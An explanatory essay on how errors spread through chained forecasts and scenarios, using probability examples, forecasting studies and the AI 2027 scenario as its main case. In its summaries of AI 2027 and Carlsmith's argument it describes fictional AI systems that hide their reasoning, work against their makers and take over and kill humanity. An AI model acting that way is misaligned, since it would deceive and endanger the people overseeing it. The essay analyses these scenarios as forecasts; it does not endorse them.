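# Error cascades in chained predictions: how one faulty premise changes a whole scenario

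## What a chained prediction is

A chained prediction is a set of forecasts in which the forecaster makes the later ones assuming that the earlier ones will come true. A couple makes one when they expect to sell their flat by May, buy a house by July and send their daughter to the school next door to it in September. The third forecast makes little sense without the other two. Intelligence analysts, climate researchers and military planners make longer chains. A scenario is a chained prediction told as a dated account of one possible future, in which events lead to one another.

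The word "scenario" also has looser uses. Scholars of foresight, the study of possible futures, admit to considerable confusion about its meaning, according to *Defining scenario* (2018). Some apply it to any description of an alternative future, which *The current state of scenario development* (2007) lists among the field's confusions. The narrower meaning, which covers only stories, is the useful one for studying how mistakes spread, since a snapshot of the year 2040 has no sequence of events for a mistake to spread through.

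### Premises, links and details

A premise is a claim, about how the world works or about an early event, that later forecasts depend on. One premise of the couple's plan, which they may never have said aloud, is that a bank will lend them the difference between the price of the flat and the price of the house.

A link is the dependence of one event on another, and it takes two probabilities to describe. Suppose the couple have a 70% chance of buying the house if the flat sells, and a 10% chance if it doesn't (an aunt might help). We couldn't tell from the 70% alone whether the purchase depends on the sale, because the chance might be 70% even if the flat doesn't sell.

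A detail is a part of the scenario that little or nothing later depends on. The colour of the couple's removal van is a detail, so little or nothing else changes if they picture a green van and a blue one arrives. Whether a fact is a detail depends on the rest of the scenario. If the house is at the end of a very narrow lane, the van's width is no longer a detail, though its colour still is.

A load-bearing premise is one whose falsity would change much of what follows. Without the bank loan, there is probably no house, no new school and no van. The term comes from military planning. *Assumption-based planning* (1993), a RAND report for the US Army by James Dewar and colleagues, set out a method for very uncertain times. It counted an assumption as important if its negation would significantly change the plan. The Lateral Lens' *Assumption-Based Planning* recounts that Dewar's later work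 called such assumptions load-bearing. Dewar's book on the method, *Assumption-Based Planning*, looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. The couple's plan would collapse if an earthquake levelled the town, so "no earthquake" is load-bearing, but in most towns nobody needs to worry about it. The trouble comes from load-bearing premises that might well be false, particularly those that nobody remembers adopting. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning*, a summary of the book, traces many failures to assumptions that an organisation's leaders had "forgotten" they were making.

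### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B among only those futures in which A happens. As long as A is possible at all, the definition is

P(B given A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that both events happen: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A). Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the step for a third event C gives the chain rule:

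P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Let A be the sale of the flat by May, B the purchase of the house by July, and C the daughter's place at the school in September. Say the couple have an 80% chance of selling, a 70% chance of buying if they have sold, and a 90% chance of the school place if they have done both. The probability that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, or about even odds, and each further uncertain step would lower it.

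The words "given A" matter because the couple's chance of buying depends on whether their flat sells. Their overall chance of buying, whether or not it sells, is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. A forecaster who multiplied 0.8 by 0.58 would put the chance of both sale and purchase at about 46%, when it is really 56%. The lower figure ignores the fact that the sale and the purchase tend to happen together.

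The other half of the probability is split among three outcomes. The flat fails to sell (20%), it sells but the couple find no house (24%), or they get the house but the school turns their daughter down (between 5% and 6%). All three count equally as misses for the full story, even though the couple are probably still in the flat in the first case and nearly everything they forecast has come true in the third.

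### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, is a full-length example of a scenario with all these parts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and was a governance researcher at the AI company OpenAI, wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a prize-winning forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had founded an AI safety advocacy group; and Romeo Dean, who specialises in AI chips. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more readable.

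The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the trained parameters) of its model Agent-2, and the race between the two countries tightens. A month later OpenBrain has a system that codes better than any human, research accelerates, and by the end of the year the company has superintelligence. Its safety researchers find evidence that a later model, Agent-4, is working against them. Someone leaks their memo, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to slow down. In the "race" ending they continue, the AI systems gradually take over the economy and the state, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company fixes the underlying problem and the committee stays in control.

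At the core of this is a chained prediction in the strict sense, with four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
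| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

*Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) discusses each gap between milestones separately, such as how long a company that has the superhuman coder would take to get the superhuman researcher. The forecasters first estimate how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shorten the estimate to allow for help from the AI systems already built. For example, if a step would take humans four years and the AI systems made research ten times faster, it would take about five months. The forecasters' published ranges for these later steps all assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.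 A reader can therefore think that date is far too early and still accept the gaps that follow it, or accept the date but reject the gaps.

Kokotajlo's team also wrote the scenario as a chain, one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. Then they threw it away and did it again. Kokotajlo told the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that when they reached the wilder parts of 2027, they would stop to run war games and take ideas from what the players did. The scenario's page gives the number of these exercises as about 25, while the AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives it as "more than a dozen". In one game, the players had their AI systems invent a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese leaders could then check each other's promises, which made a treaty possible. The president could also test his own staff for loyalty,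 which ended in a coup and a countercoup. Kokotajlo's team had not been thinking about lie detectors, and adding one changed almost everything that followed.

More than a hundred people commented on the draft in the largest round of feedback, at the end of December 2024. Lifland, interviewed for episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), recalled that by then the authors could adjust the figures for computing power without changing much else, but moving the arrival of superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. This is weak evidence about which parts the rest of the scenario depends on, because a date can be tedious to change simply because it appears on every page, and shifting every event back a year might leave the plot as it was.

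The authors finished the race ending first and then wrote a branch, a second version that departs from the first at a stated event, in this case the committee's decision. They wanted to show what success might look like, and Lifland also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. For a while they tried to write a hopeful ending that would still work if making the AI systems safe took much longer than a few months, but they could not find international politics for it that seemed realistic. The published slowdown ending therefore rests on the premise that a short delay is enough, and Lifland concedes that the people in that ending could not have been confident of it.

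### What the authors claimed for it

The AI Futures Project called its scenario, *AI 2027*, its "best guess" and one of many possible futures, and said its goal was predictive accuracy. Kokotajlo told Sun that the probability of this exact sequence of events was extremely small, but that he expected broad similarities with what happens. At the launch, Kokotajlo (2025) said he hoped the story would "rhyme with reality".

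The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for superhuman AI to arrive, but did not claim that it would arrive then. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and the others' were later in the 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Newspapers nevertheless reported a confident prediction of 2027. The group has since revised its dates several times, and it objected to those reports in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The team also did not recommend either of the story's endings as a plan.

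Their confidence also fell as the story went on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended measured trends. They regarded April 2027 as the last period that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction", and after that they were guessing at the strategy of systems smarter than themselves.

A best-guess scenario that uses the likeliest event in every month will contain too few drastic events. In Lifland's example, some drastic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any single month is that nothing drastic happens, yet over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^24, or about 52%. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably made this mistake. Hudson Institute's older *The Use of Scenarios* similarly warns that real history is likely to include sequences that most observers would have found implausible.

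The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* presents its scenarios as "not predictive". Its researchers started with the 512 possible combinations of answers to nine yes-or-no questions about AI, discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. They still had to judge how one development affects the likelihood of another. For example, they discarded every future with an escalating US–China AI rivalry but no automated AI research, because they thought the first unlikely without the second. If they were wrong, the set is missing those futures, and no failed forecast will reveal the mistake because the scenarios make no forecasts.

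### Three kinds of mistake

A scenario can start from a false premise. In *AI 2027*, the AI systems of spring 2027 begin to reason in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that people cannot read. *AI 2027* says that if the systems that automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, misaligned goals would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". It also lists substitutes for neuralese, such as an efficient artificial language that humans find hard to follow. The story could therefore still hold without neuralese, but it depends on the broader premise that humans lose the ability to follow what the systems are thinking.

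A scenario can also be wrong about whether one event causes another, even if both events happen. Suppose that China steals the weights of a leading American model and the arms race then intensifies, as in the story, but that it would have intensified just as much without the theft. Anyone scoring the forecasts one by one would mark both as correct. But a government that read the scenario and spent heavily on guarding model weights to calm the race would have been misled.

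An author can also get a detail wrong. *AI 2027* has Vice President Vance winning the 2028 election, though Kokotajlo says he is not arguing for it. His earlier forecast, from 2021, put American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022. It also predicted that AI would beat humans at the board game Diplomacy about three years later than it did. Alexander still found the 2021 forecast a "basically reasonable history" of the years it covered.

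Details like these are the easiest mistakes to catch, since they can be checked against a calendar or an election result. A wrong link can pass every check of that sort. How easy a mistake is to find is therefore a poor guide to how much damage it does. The damage depends on how many later forecasts would have been sound without the mistake, and how much worse it makes each one.

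## Why a long chain is unlikely even when each step is plausible

A scenario can fail to come true even if it contains no mistakes. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, every premise behind it is true, and each step has a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. By the chain rule, the probability that all ten steps happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, it is about 12%.

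In an error cascade, a false premise spoils later forecasts that would have been sound had it been true. People confuse this with the low probability of a long chain because both leave behind a story that didn't happen, but they differ in how much of the story fails. Suppose a scenario contains twenty independent forecasts, each with a 90% chance of coming true. On average eighteen come true, even though there is only a 12% chance that all twenty do. Now suppose that ten of the twenty can't happen without a certain premise, and the premise is false. Those ten all fail, however carefully the forecaster estimated each one. The low probability of a whole story is therefore a poor guide to how much of it will come true.

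### Why a longer story can seem likelier

Adding an event to a story can make it more convincing but never more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The rest estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

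The forecasters' average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. They rated the combination more than three times as likely, although the suspension happens in every future where both events happen. Judging "A and B" more probable than B alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The gap was smaller for a similar pair of questions about American oil consumption, where the forecasters gave 0.22% to a 30% drop in consumption and 0.36% to the same drop together with a dramatic rise in prices.

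Each group saw only one version, so no single forecaster contradicted himself. But the invasion evidently supplied a reason for the break that the first group had overlooked or underweighted. Tversky and Kahneman, who published the results in 1983, suggested that people first judge how likely the break would be if the invasion happened, which is easier, and that this high estimate raises their estimate of both events happening.

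Their other experiments support the idea that a causal link makes a combination of events seem more likely. They asked students whether it was more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack or that he had had one and was over 55. About 58% chose the second. The share fell to 29% when the question combined one man's heart attack with the age of another, unrelated man.

The wording of the question matters too. *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such biases vanish if people think about frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found a similar effect. When students estimated percentages for the heart attack question, 65% made the error. When they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% did, and when they also had to estimate first how many were over 55, only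 11% did. The students were answering questions about a health survey, so it's less clear how much this would help an analyst thinking about a war that has never happened. Still, the results suggest that readers of a scenario could guard against the error by estimating how likely the cause is before estimating how likely the cause and its effect are together.

### The objection to AI 2027

The critic SE Gyges objected to *AI 2027* because each departure from the story makes the later events less likely. If the superhuman coder doesn't arrive in March 2027, the superhuman researcher is less likely to arrive in August, and superintelligence is even less likely to arrive in December. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Sun raised a related worry with Kokotajlo, that the way the story is told makes its later parts feel certain, even though multiplying the probabilities of the steps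 makes them very improbable.

Kokotajlo accepted the arithmetic but still expected the real future to resemble the story in many ways. He also thought a whole tree of scenarios would make readers less prone to the illusion of certainty. His team was writing two more branches and had run a contest for other people's scenarios, but the contest drew only about 15 entries, most of them poor.

So the two sides agree about the exact story, but Gyges's claim about the later events is stronger than the arithmetic supports, because it holds only where a later event needs the earlier ones. The couple with the flat to sell have about even odds of completing their plan. If it fails, they might still rent near the school, or the school might take children from further away. If their daughter gets a place in 30% of the futures where the plan fails, her overall chance is about 65%. One reader made a similar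 reply to Gyges, arguing that even if a civil war destroyed every American AI company, the story's Chinese company would probably still try to build superhuman coders and automate AI research, and might still end up with a system that works against it.

The same reader expected reality to match the story once AI agents reach the abilities it gives them in January 2027, whenever that happens. This keeps the order of events but drops the dates. Gyges answered that nobody knows how to predict when such things will happen, which is a fair complaint about a scenario that gives a month for nearly every event.

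One weakness in Kokotajlo's answer is that a long story will resemble the future in some respects almost whatever happens, so "many similarities" is hard to get wrong unless the forecaster says beforehand which similarities count. More branches would help with this, because an event that turns up in branches with very different beginnings probably doesn't depend on any one of those beginnings. But the same authors may have carried the same unexamined premise into every branch. Adding branches also wouldn't cover much more of the future, since three branches with a 1% chance each cover 3% of it.

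### The multiple-stage fallacy

A critic who distrusts long stories can make the opposite mistake and judge an outcome too unlikely. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party convention. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, which Silver rounded to 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

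Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, used Silver's forecast as his main example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster commits this fallacy by splitting a claim into many steps, giving each a cautious probability and multiplying them into a tiny number, without raising the later probabilities to reflect what success at the earlier steps would have revealed. The chain rule is sound, but Yudkowsky thought Silver had misapplied it by estimating Trump's chances at the later stages from his position in August 2015.

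A small model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and a 90% chance that he was a weak one, with a 45% chance of passing each stage. His chance of passing the first stage is then just under 50%, within Silver's limit. But weak candidates seldom survive four stages. If Trump survived them, the chance that he was strong would have risen from 10% to 64%, and his chance of passing the fifth stage would be about 74%. His chance of passing all six is about 6%, nearly four times what Silver's six halves give. Multiplying six halves would be right only if the stages were like tosses of a fair coin, where getting four heads doesn't change the odds of the fifth toss.

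By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages, and prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, gave him a 75% chance of the nomination. Silver's original figures would have given him 25% at that point, with two stages left at 50% each. Yudkowsky argues that people rarely adjust their estimates as much when they only imagine a surprising success as when they see it happen. Silver had changed his estimate a little by then; *New America's Democracy's Revenge* puts it at about 5% in September 2015.

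Yudkowsky also wrote that a forecaster may treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. That happened here, since Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. Yudkowsky added that people avoid giving very high or very low probabilities, so anyone who wants a claim to look unlikely can keep adding stages.

Trump's victory alone can't prove that 2% was too low, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Silver made this point in May 2016, but *Business Insider's NATE SILVER* also quotes him as saying "We made a big mistake". He had relied on educated guesses when he should have built a statistical model. *We didn’t just get unlucky (2016)* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016) doubted that this revision was any more rigorous than the original,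 and suspected that Silver wouldn't have made it if Trump had lost. Wang's own forecast in January had simply followed the polls, which already pointed to Trump. On that view, Silver would have done better not to divide the race into stages.

Yudkowsky went further and called the whole approach "a doomed methodology". Another of his bad examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of his own chances with cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy? (2016)*, pointing out that his probabilities were conditional, each assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded. He had thought it fairly unlikely, for example, that running a simulation of his brain would prove too expensive, because a society able to attempt it would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that it is hard to adjust fully for such imagined successes, but noted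 that businesses routinely break a sale into steps, such as visiting a website, signing up and paying, and get decent predictions by multiplying the probabilities.

The comparison is helpful, though it supports less than Kaufman wanted. A business can measure the conditional probability directly by counting how many of the thousands of people who sign up go on to pay. Nobody could count outcomes across thousands of Trump wins in New Hampshire. The method is sound in both cases, but a scenario's author has to guess the probabilities that a business can measure.

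### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave a more careful example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He divided the case for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, into six premises. He then gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
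|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity as a whole loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
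| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith acknowledges that he is assigning subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims. In May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Modest increases in the individual probabilities can double the result. If the first five were 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the last stayed at 95%, the product would be 10.4%. Carlsmith didn't present his revision this way, but the difference between 5% and 10% deserves little weight when few people could say with confidence whether the fifth premise has a 40% or a 46% chance of being true.

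One commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* objected that a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 means 95% confidence that none will happen, which seemed far too confident. Carlsmith had already allowed for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, but only by a percentage point or two. Restating an estimate this way is a good way to check whether someone believes the product of their own guesses, but it doesn't show that the product is wrong. People are rightly more than 95% sure that many conceivable disasters won't happen. To show that the estimate is too low, a critic would have to say which of the six numbers is too low or describe a likely route to catastrophe that avoids one of the premises.

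### How small errors add up

The effect of small errors is easiest to see when every step has the same probability. Suppose that each of ten steps really has an 80% chance, given the ones before it. The whole chain then has a probability of 10.7%. A forecaster who puts every step at 75% gets 5.6%, about half the true figure, and one who puts every step at 85% gets 19.7%, nearly double. Schomaker (2016), in *Caveats on Bayesian and hidden-Markov models*, gives the general rule: if each of n true probabilities is P and each guess is off by e, the product is off by a factor of

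(1 + e/P)^n

Here e/P is −0.05/0.8, or about −6%, and ten errors of 6% in the same direction cut the result by almost half.

Errors that point in different directions partly cancel. If the ten guesses are each typically five percentage points off but as likely to be high as low, the product is typically off by about 20%. Schomaker's simulations gave much larger errors, about 100% of the true value for chains of ten and 200% for chains of twenty, or 50% and 80% when the errors followed a bell curve. But that work was about handwriting recognition programs, and the simulated probabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so many were close to zero, where even a small error is proportionally very large. Steps in a scenario are seldom that improbable, so these percentages don't apply to scenarios, though in both cases the error grows with the length of the chain. Errors that all point the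 same way are a greater danger for a scenario. For example, a forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% for anything will underestimate every nearly certain step.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error in arguments built on "or". If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a true probability of 5%, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, which sounds just as modest, gets 65%. Listing many possible routes can therefore exaggerate a danger as easily as listing many necessary steps can understate it.

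Kaufman suggests catching both errors by estimating the same thing at two levels of detail. Someone might give a 50% chance to a war and then, when asked separately, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China. These estimates are inconsistent unless the person thinks any war would be against both countries at once.

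## How a false premise passes from one forecast to the next

A failed forecast belongs to an error cascade if it was reasonable given the premise and would probably have come true if the premise had been true. For example, a couple selling their flat might assume that a bank will lend to them, and so expect to get a house and a school place. If the bank refuses, they lose both, and both forecasts belong to the cascade because they would probably have come true with the loan. If the couple also wrongly expected their flat to sell for more than any other in the street, mainly because they were fond of it, that forecast doesn't belong to the cascade, because a loan wouldn't have changed the sale price.

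It is hard to check what would have happened with a true premise, because nobody can observe the future in which the bank agreed. The check is easier when an AI model makes the mistakes on a task with known answers. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models 68 long data-analysis jobs, averaging 33 requests each, in which later requests built on earlier results. They had the right answer to every request, so they could see what each step should have started from. They counted a mistake as a "cascade error" if the model handled the current request correctly but started from a wrong result of its own. Between 52% and 69% of each model's mistakes were failures to keep track of earlier work, and cascade errors were the largest group of these. The shares are approximate because an AI system sorted the mistakes, though its labels agreed fairly well with those of human checkers.

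The same researchers wiped the stored variables partway through a job. This slightly helped the jobs that would otherwise have gone badly and greatly harmed those that would have gone well. One would expect this if the stored work carried early mistakes forward along with everything the model had got right.

In a calculation, a wrong number usually makes every later number that uses it wrong. But events in a scenario have other causes too, so a later event can happen even if the earlier event that the author expected to cause it doesn't. How much a false premise matters therefore depends on link strength, which is the probability of the later event if the earlier one happens, minus its probability if the earlier one doesn't.

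### The rule for a simple chain

Suppose a forecaster expects a ferry company to start daily sailings to a small island. If the ferry runs, a hotel will probably open. If the hotel opens, the island's shop will probably survive. If the shop survives, the school will probably stay open, because the shopkeeper's four children are half its pupils.

| Event | Chance if the event before it happens | Chance if it doesn't | Link strength |
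|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel opens | 90% | 10% | 0.8 |
| Shop survives | 80% | 10% | 0.7 |
| School stays open | 70% | 10% | 0.6 |

Assume for now that each event depends only on the one before it. The shop can survive with the hotel or without it, so its overall probability has two parts:

P(shop) = P(shop given hotel) × P(hotel) + P(shop given no hotel) × P(no hotel)

Mathematicians call this the rule of total probability. Since P(no hotel) is 1 − P(hotel), the equation rearranges to

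P(shop) = P(shop given no hotel) + link strength × P(hotel)

A change in the hotel's probability changes the shop's probability by that amount times the strength of the link between them. The ferry changes the hotel's probability by 0.8, so it changes the shop's by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the school's by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. In a simple chain, the premise's effect on the last event is the product of all the link strengths.

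| | Ferry runs | No ferry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel opens | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Shop survives | 0.730 | 0.170 | 0.560 |
| School stays open | 0.538 | 0.202 | 0.336 |
| All three happen | 0.504 | 0.056 | 0.448 |

Without the ferry, the full scenario becomes nine times less likely, but the school's chance of staying open falls only from 54% to 20%. The school can stay open even if the events expected to lead to that outcome don't all happen. In nearly three quarters of the futures where it stays open without a ferry, it does so without the hotel, the shop or both.

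The same numbers give the share of failures due to the false premise. In 100 futures without the ferry, the hotel fails to open in 90, but it would have failed in 10 of those even with the ferry, so the missing ferry explains 80 of the 90 failures. The school closes in about 80 futures out of 100 without the ferry and would have closed in about 46 with it, so the missing ferry explains about 34 of the 80 closures. This assumes that the ferry never causes a closure. If the ferry never comes and the school closes, the closure is slightly more likely to have happened anyway than to be part of the cascade.

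People often forget the part of the rule that covers the case where the earlier event doesn't happen. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, a book about whether a chain of reasons needs a firm starting point, report that even the philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell made this mistake. A forecaster who made it here would put the school's chance without the ferry at 5.6% instead of 20%. Lewis believed that an endless chain of merely probable reasons would reduce the conclusion's probability to zero. Atkinson and Peijnenburg show that it usually settles at a definite value instead, and that the starting point matters less as the chain gets longer.

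The same arithmetic applies to events as to reasons for beliefs. Suppose every event in a long chain has an 80% chance if the one before it happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each link then has a strength of 0.7, the difference between the two chances, and ten links together have a strength of 0.7^10, or about 0.03. The tenth event has a 35% chance if the premise is true and 32% if it is false. With more links, both figures approach one third.

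Atkinson and Peijnenburg describe an exception to this fading, in which each link comes very close to logical entailment, where one claim guarantees the next. Ten links of strength 0.98 still pass on 82% of the premise's effect. Fading is also less reassuring when every step is strictly necessary. If each event cannot happen without the one before it, a false premise makes the ending impossible, however long the chain. The product of the link strengths still shrinks, but only because each added step makes the ending less likely even when the premise is true.

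A false premise also does more damage when the later predictions are more specific. If OpenBrain's superhuman coder came late, the dates of all the later milestones in *AI 2027* would be wrong, but a forecast that some company will have a superhuman AI researcher by 2040 would be nearly as likely to come true as before.

### When an event depends on more than the one before it

The product rule works only if the ferry affects the school solely through the hotel and the shop. Once the forecaster knows whether the shop survived, news about the ferry must not change her estimate for the school. In practice it probably would, since a daily ferry might bring new families whether or not there is a shop. Suppose the ferry raises the school's chance from 10% to 50% if the shop closes. The school then has about a 65% chance with the ferry and about 20% without it. The gap is 0.444 instead of 0.336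 because the ferry now also affects the school without going through the shop.

A second route that doesn't need the ferry has the opposite effect. Say the government may pay to keep small schools open, so that the school has a 50% chance of surviving if the shop closes, whether or not the ferry runs. Its overall chance is then 65% with the ferry and 53% without. The product rule still gives the right answer once the last link's strength is lowered from 0.6 to 0.2. A forecaster who didn't know about the scheme would overestimate the harm to the school from losing the ferry by a factor of three.

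Good evidence for each of two links may not support a conclusion that depends on both. Reynolds (2026) makes this argument in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* about claims based on scores from benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. In one of his invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when each question comes with the texts needed to answer it. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos by a product that has to find its own texts. These results don't show that the lawyers' final memos are nearly always sound, because neither study checked for omissions. If the product overlooks a decisive case in one memo out of five, and nothing in the memo reveals this, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both results are correct.

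Reynolds also describes a real case. Companies advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (statements the AI has made up), on the grounds that the tools draw on authoritative databases. Researchers tested two such products and found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The error in his other invented example is harder to spot. This time both studies cover the same AI systems and requests, and they define defects the same way. Systems with higher benchmark scores produce fewer defective drafts, and lawyers catch 90% of the defects overall. But the defects from the better systems are mostly omissions, which lawyers tend to miss, while those from the worse systems are mostly invented citations, which lawyers tend to catch.

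Suppose a weak system writes 180 defective drafts in a thousand and lawyers catch 171 of them, while a strong system writes 20 in a thousand and lawyers catch 9. Across both systems, the lawyers catch 180 of 200 defects, or 90%. A forecaster who applied that rate to each system would expect 18 defective final memos from the weak one and 2 from the strong one. The actual numbers are 9 and 11, so the system that writes fewer defective drafts ends up with slightly more defective final memos. The forecaster needed the catch rate for each system but had only the average. This is the same problem as in the island example, where the ferry still mattered to the school after she had allowed for the shop.

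Reynolds' examples show that such failures are possible, but not how common they are. Scenario writers are exposed to them because they often take forecasts from different sources. For example, a forecaster might take the date of a superhuman coder from a survey about AI that writes better code than any human, and the resulting boost to research from a study that assumes many cheap copies. Both forecasts could be right, and research might still not speed up if even one copy were very expensive to run.

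### Shared premises

A premise that several events depend on directly does more damage than one at the start of a chain, because its effect reaches each event without weakening along the way. Suppose three events each have a 90% chance if a premise is true and a 10% chance if it is false, and are otherwise independent. The probability that all three happen is 0.9^3 = 0.729 if the premise is true and 0.1^3 = 0.001 if it is false. The average number of events that happen falls from 2.7 to 0.3. In the island chain, where the premise has the same 0.8 effect on the first event, the average falls only from about 2.2 to 0.5.

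A forecaster who doesn't notice the shared premise will also misjudge how often the events happen together. If she gives the premise even odds, she should give each event a 50% chance. If she then treats the three events as independent, she will put the chance of all three at 12.5%. The correct figure is 36.5%, and the chance that none of them happens is also 36.5%.

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, has a premise of this kind, which is that a single American company dominates. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down the projects of the five leading American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The rivals' leaders accept this and get places in the new organisation. The scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) starts from a different premise, in which two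 strong competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain at the beginning of 2027.

With rivals that close, several parts of the original story become doubtful at once. A committee that slowed OpenBrain wouldn't slow its rivals. Proof that OpenBrain's model was working against its makers wouldn't show whether the rivals' models were doing the same. Companies with a real chance of winning would have less reason to hand over their computers. None of these problems causes the others, so someone following the story from event to event could fix one and miss the rest.

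The newer scenario also changes a second premise, how Agent-4 behaves when OpenBrain tries to shut it down. This makes the story fuller, but it weakens the test because a reader can't easily tell which change caused any difference in the ending.

### Thresholds and reversals

When an outcome depends on whether a quantity reaches a certain level, no single number describes the link between them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. If one of the six had switched sides, the vote would have been tied, and if two had, the committee would have voted to carry on. Suppose two premises were each responsible for a different member's vote. Testing them separately might suggest that neither matters, even though the story depends on at least one of them being true.

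The same ending has another kind of threshold, which is how accurate a lie detector for AI systems must be before the companies act on its results. The companies had owned such detectors before but ignored them because they gave so many false alarms, and they would presumably have ignored a somewhat better one too. OpenBrain's staff eventually expose Agent-4 with the help of a much better detector, which contributes to the evidence for shutting Agent-4 down.

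A link can also be negative, meaning that the earlier event makes the later one less likely. The product rule still works in this case, and two negative links in a row give a positive result, so a false premise can make an ending more likely. Links that are positive in some circumstances and negative in others are harder to handle. If an event raises the chance of war by 20 percentage points in half of the possible futures and lowers it by 20 in the other half, its average effect is zero. An author who looked only at the average would mistake a very important event for a minor one.

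Kokotajlo describes a reversal of this sort in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. While writing an earlier, unpublished scenario at OpenAI, he realised that once one company is clearly ahead, the companies a couple of months behind have an interest in making a fuss about safety and demanding regulation. The same company could therefore act in opposite ways depending on whether it is ahead or behind. If a scenario names the wrong leader, its forecasts about which companies want regulation may all be backwards, although a forecast that the companies behind will call for regulation could still be right.

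### Lie detectors

Much of the scenario in Kokotajlo's war game seems to depend on its lie detectors, which made a treaty possible and set off a coup. In his account, the leaders of both countries could take the test every day and answer whether anyone on their side was breaking the treaty or thinking of breaking it. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to hide it from their chain of command.

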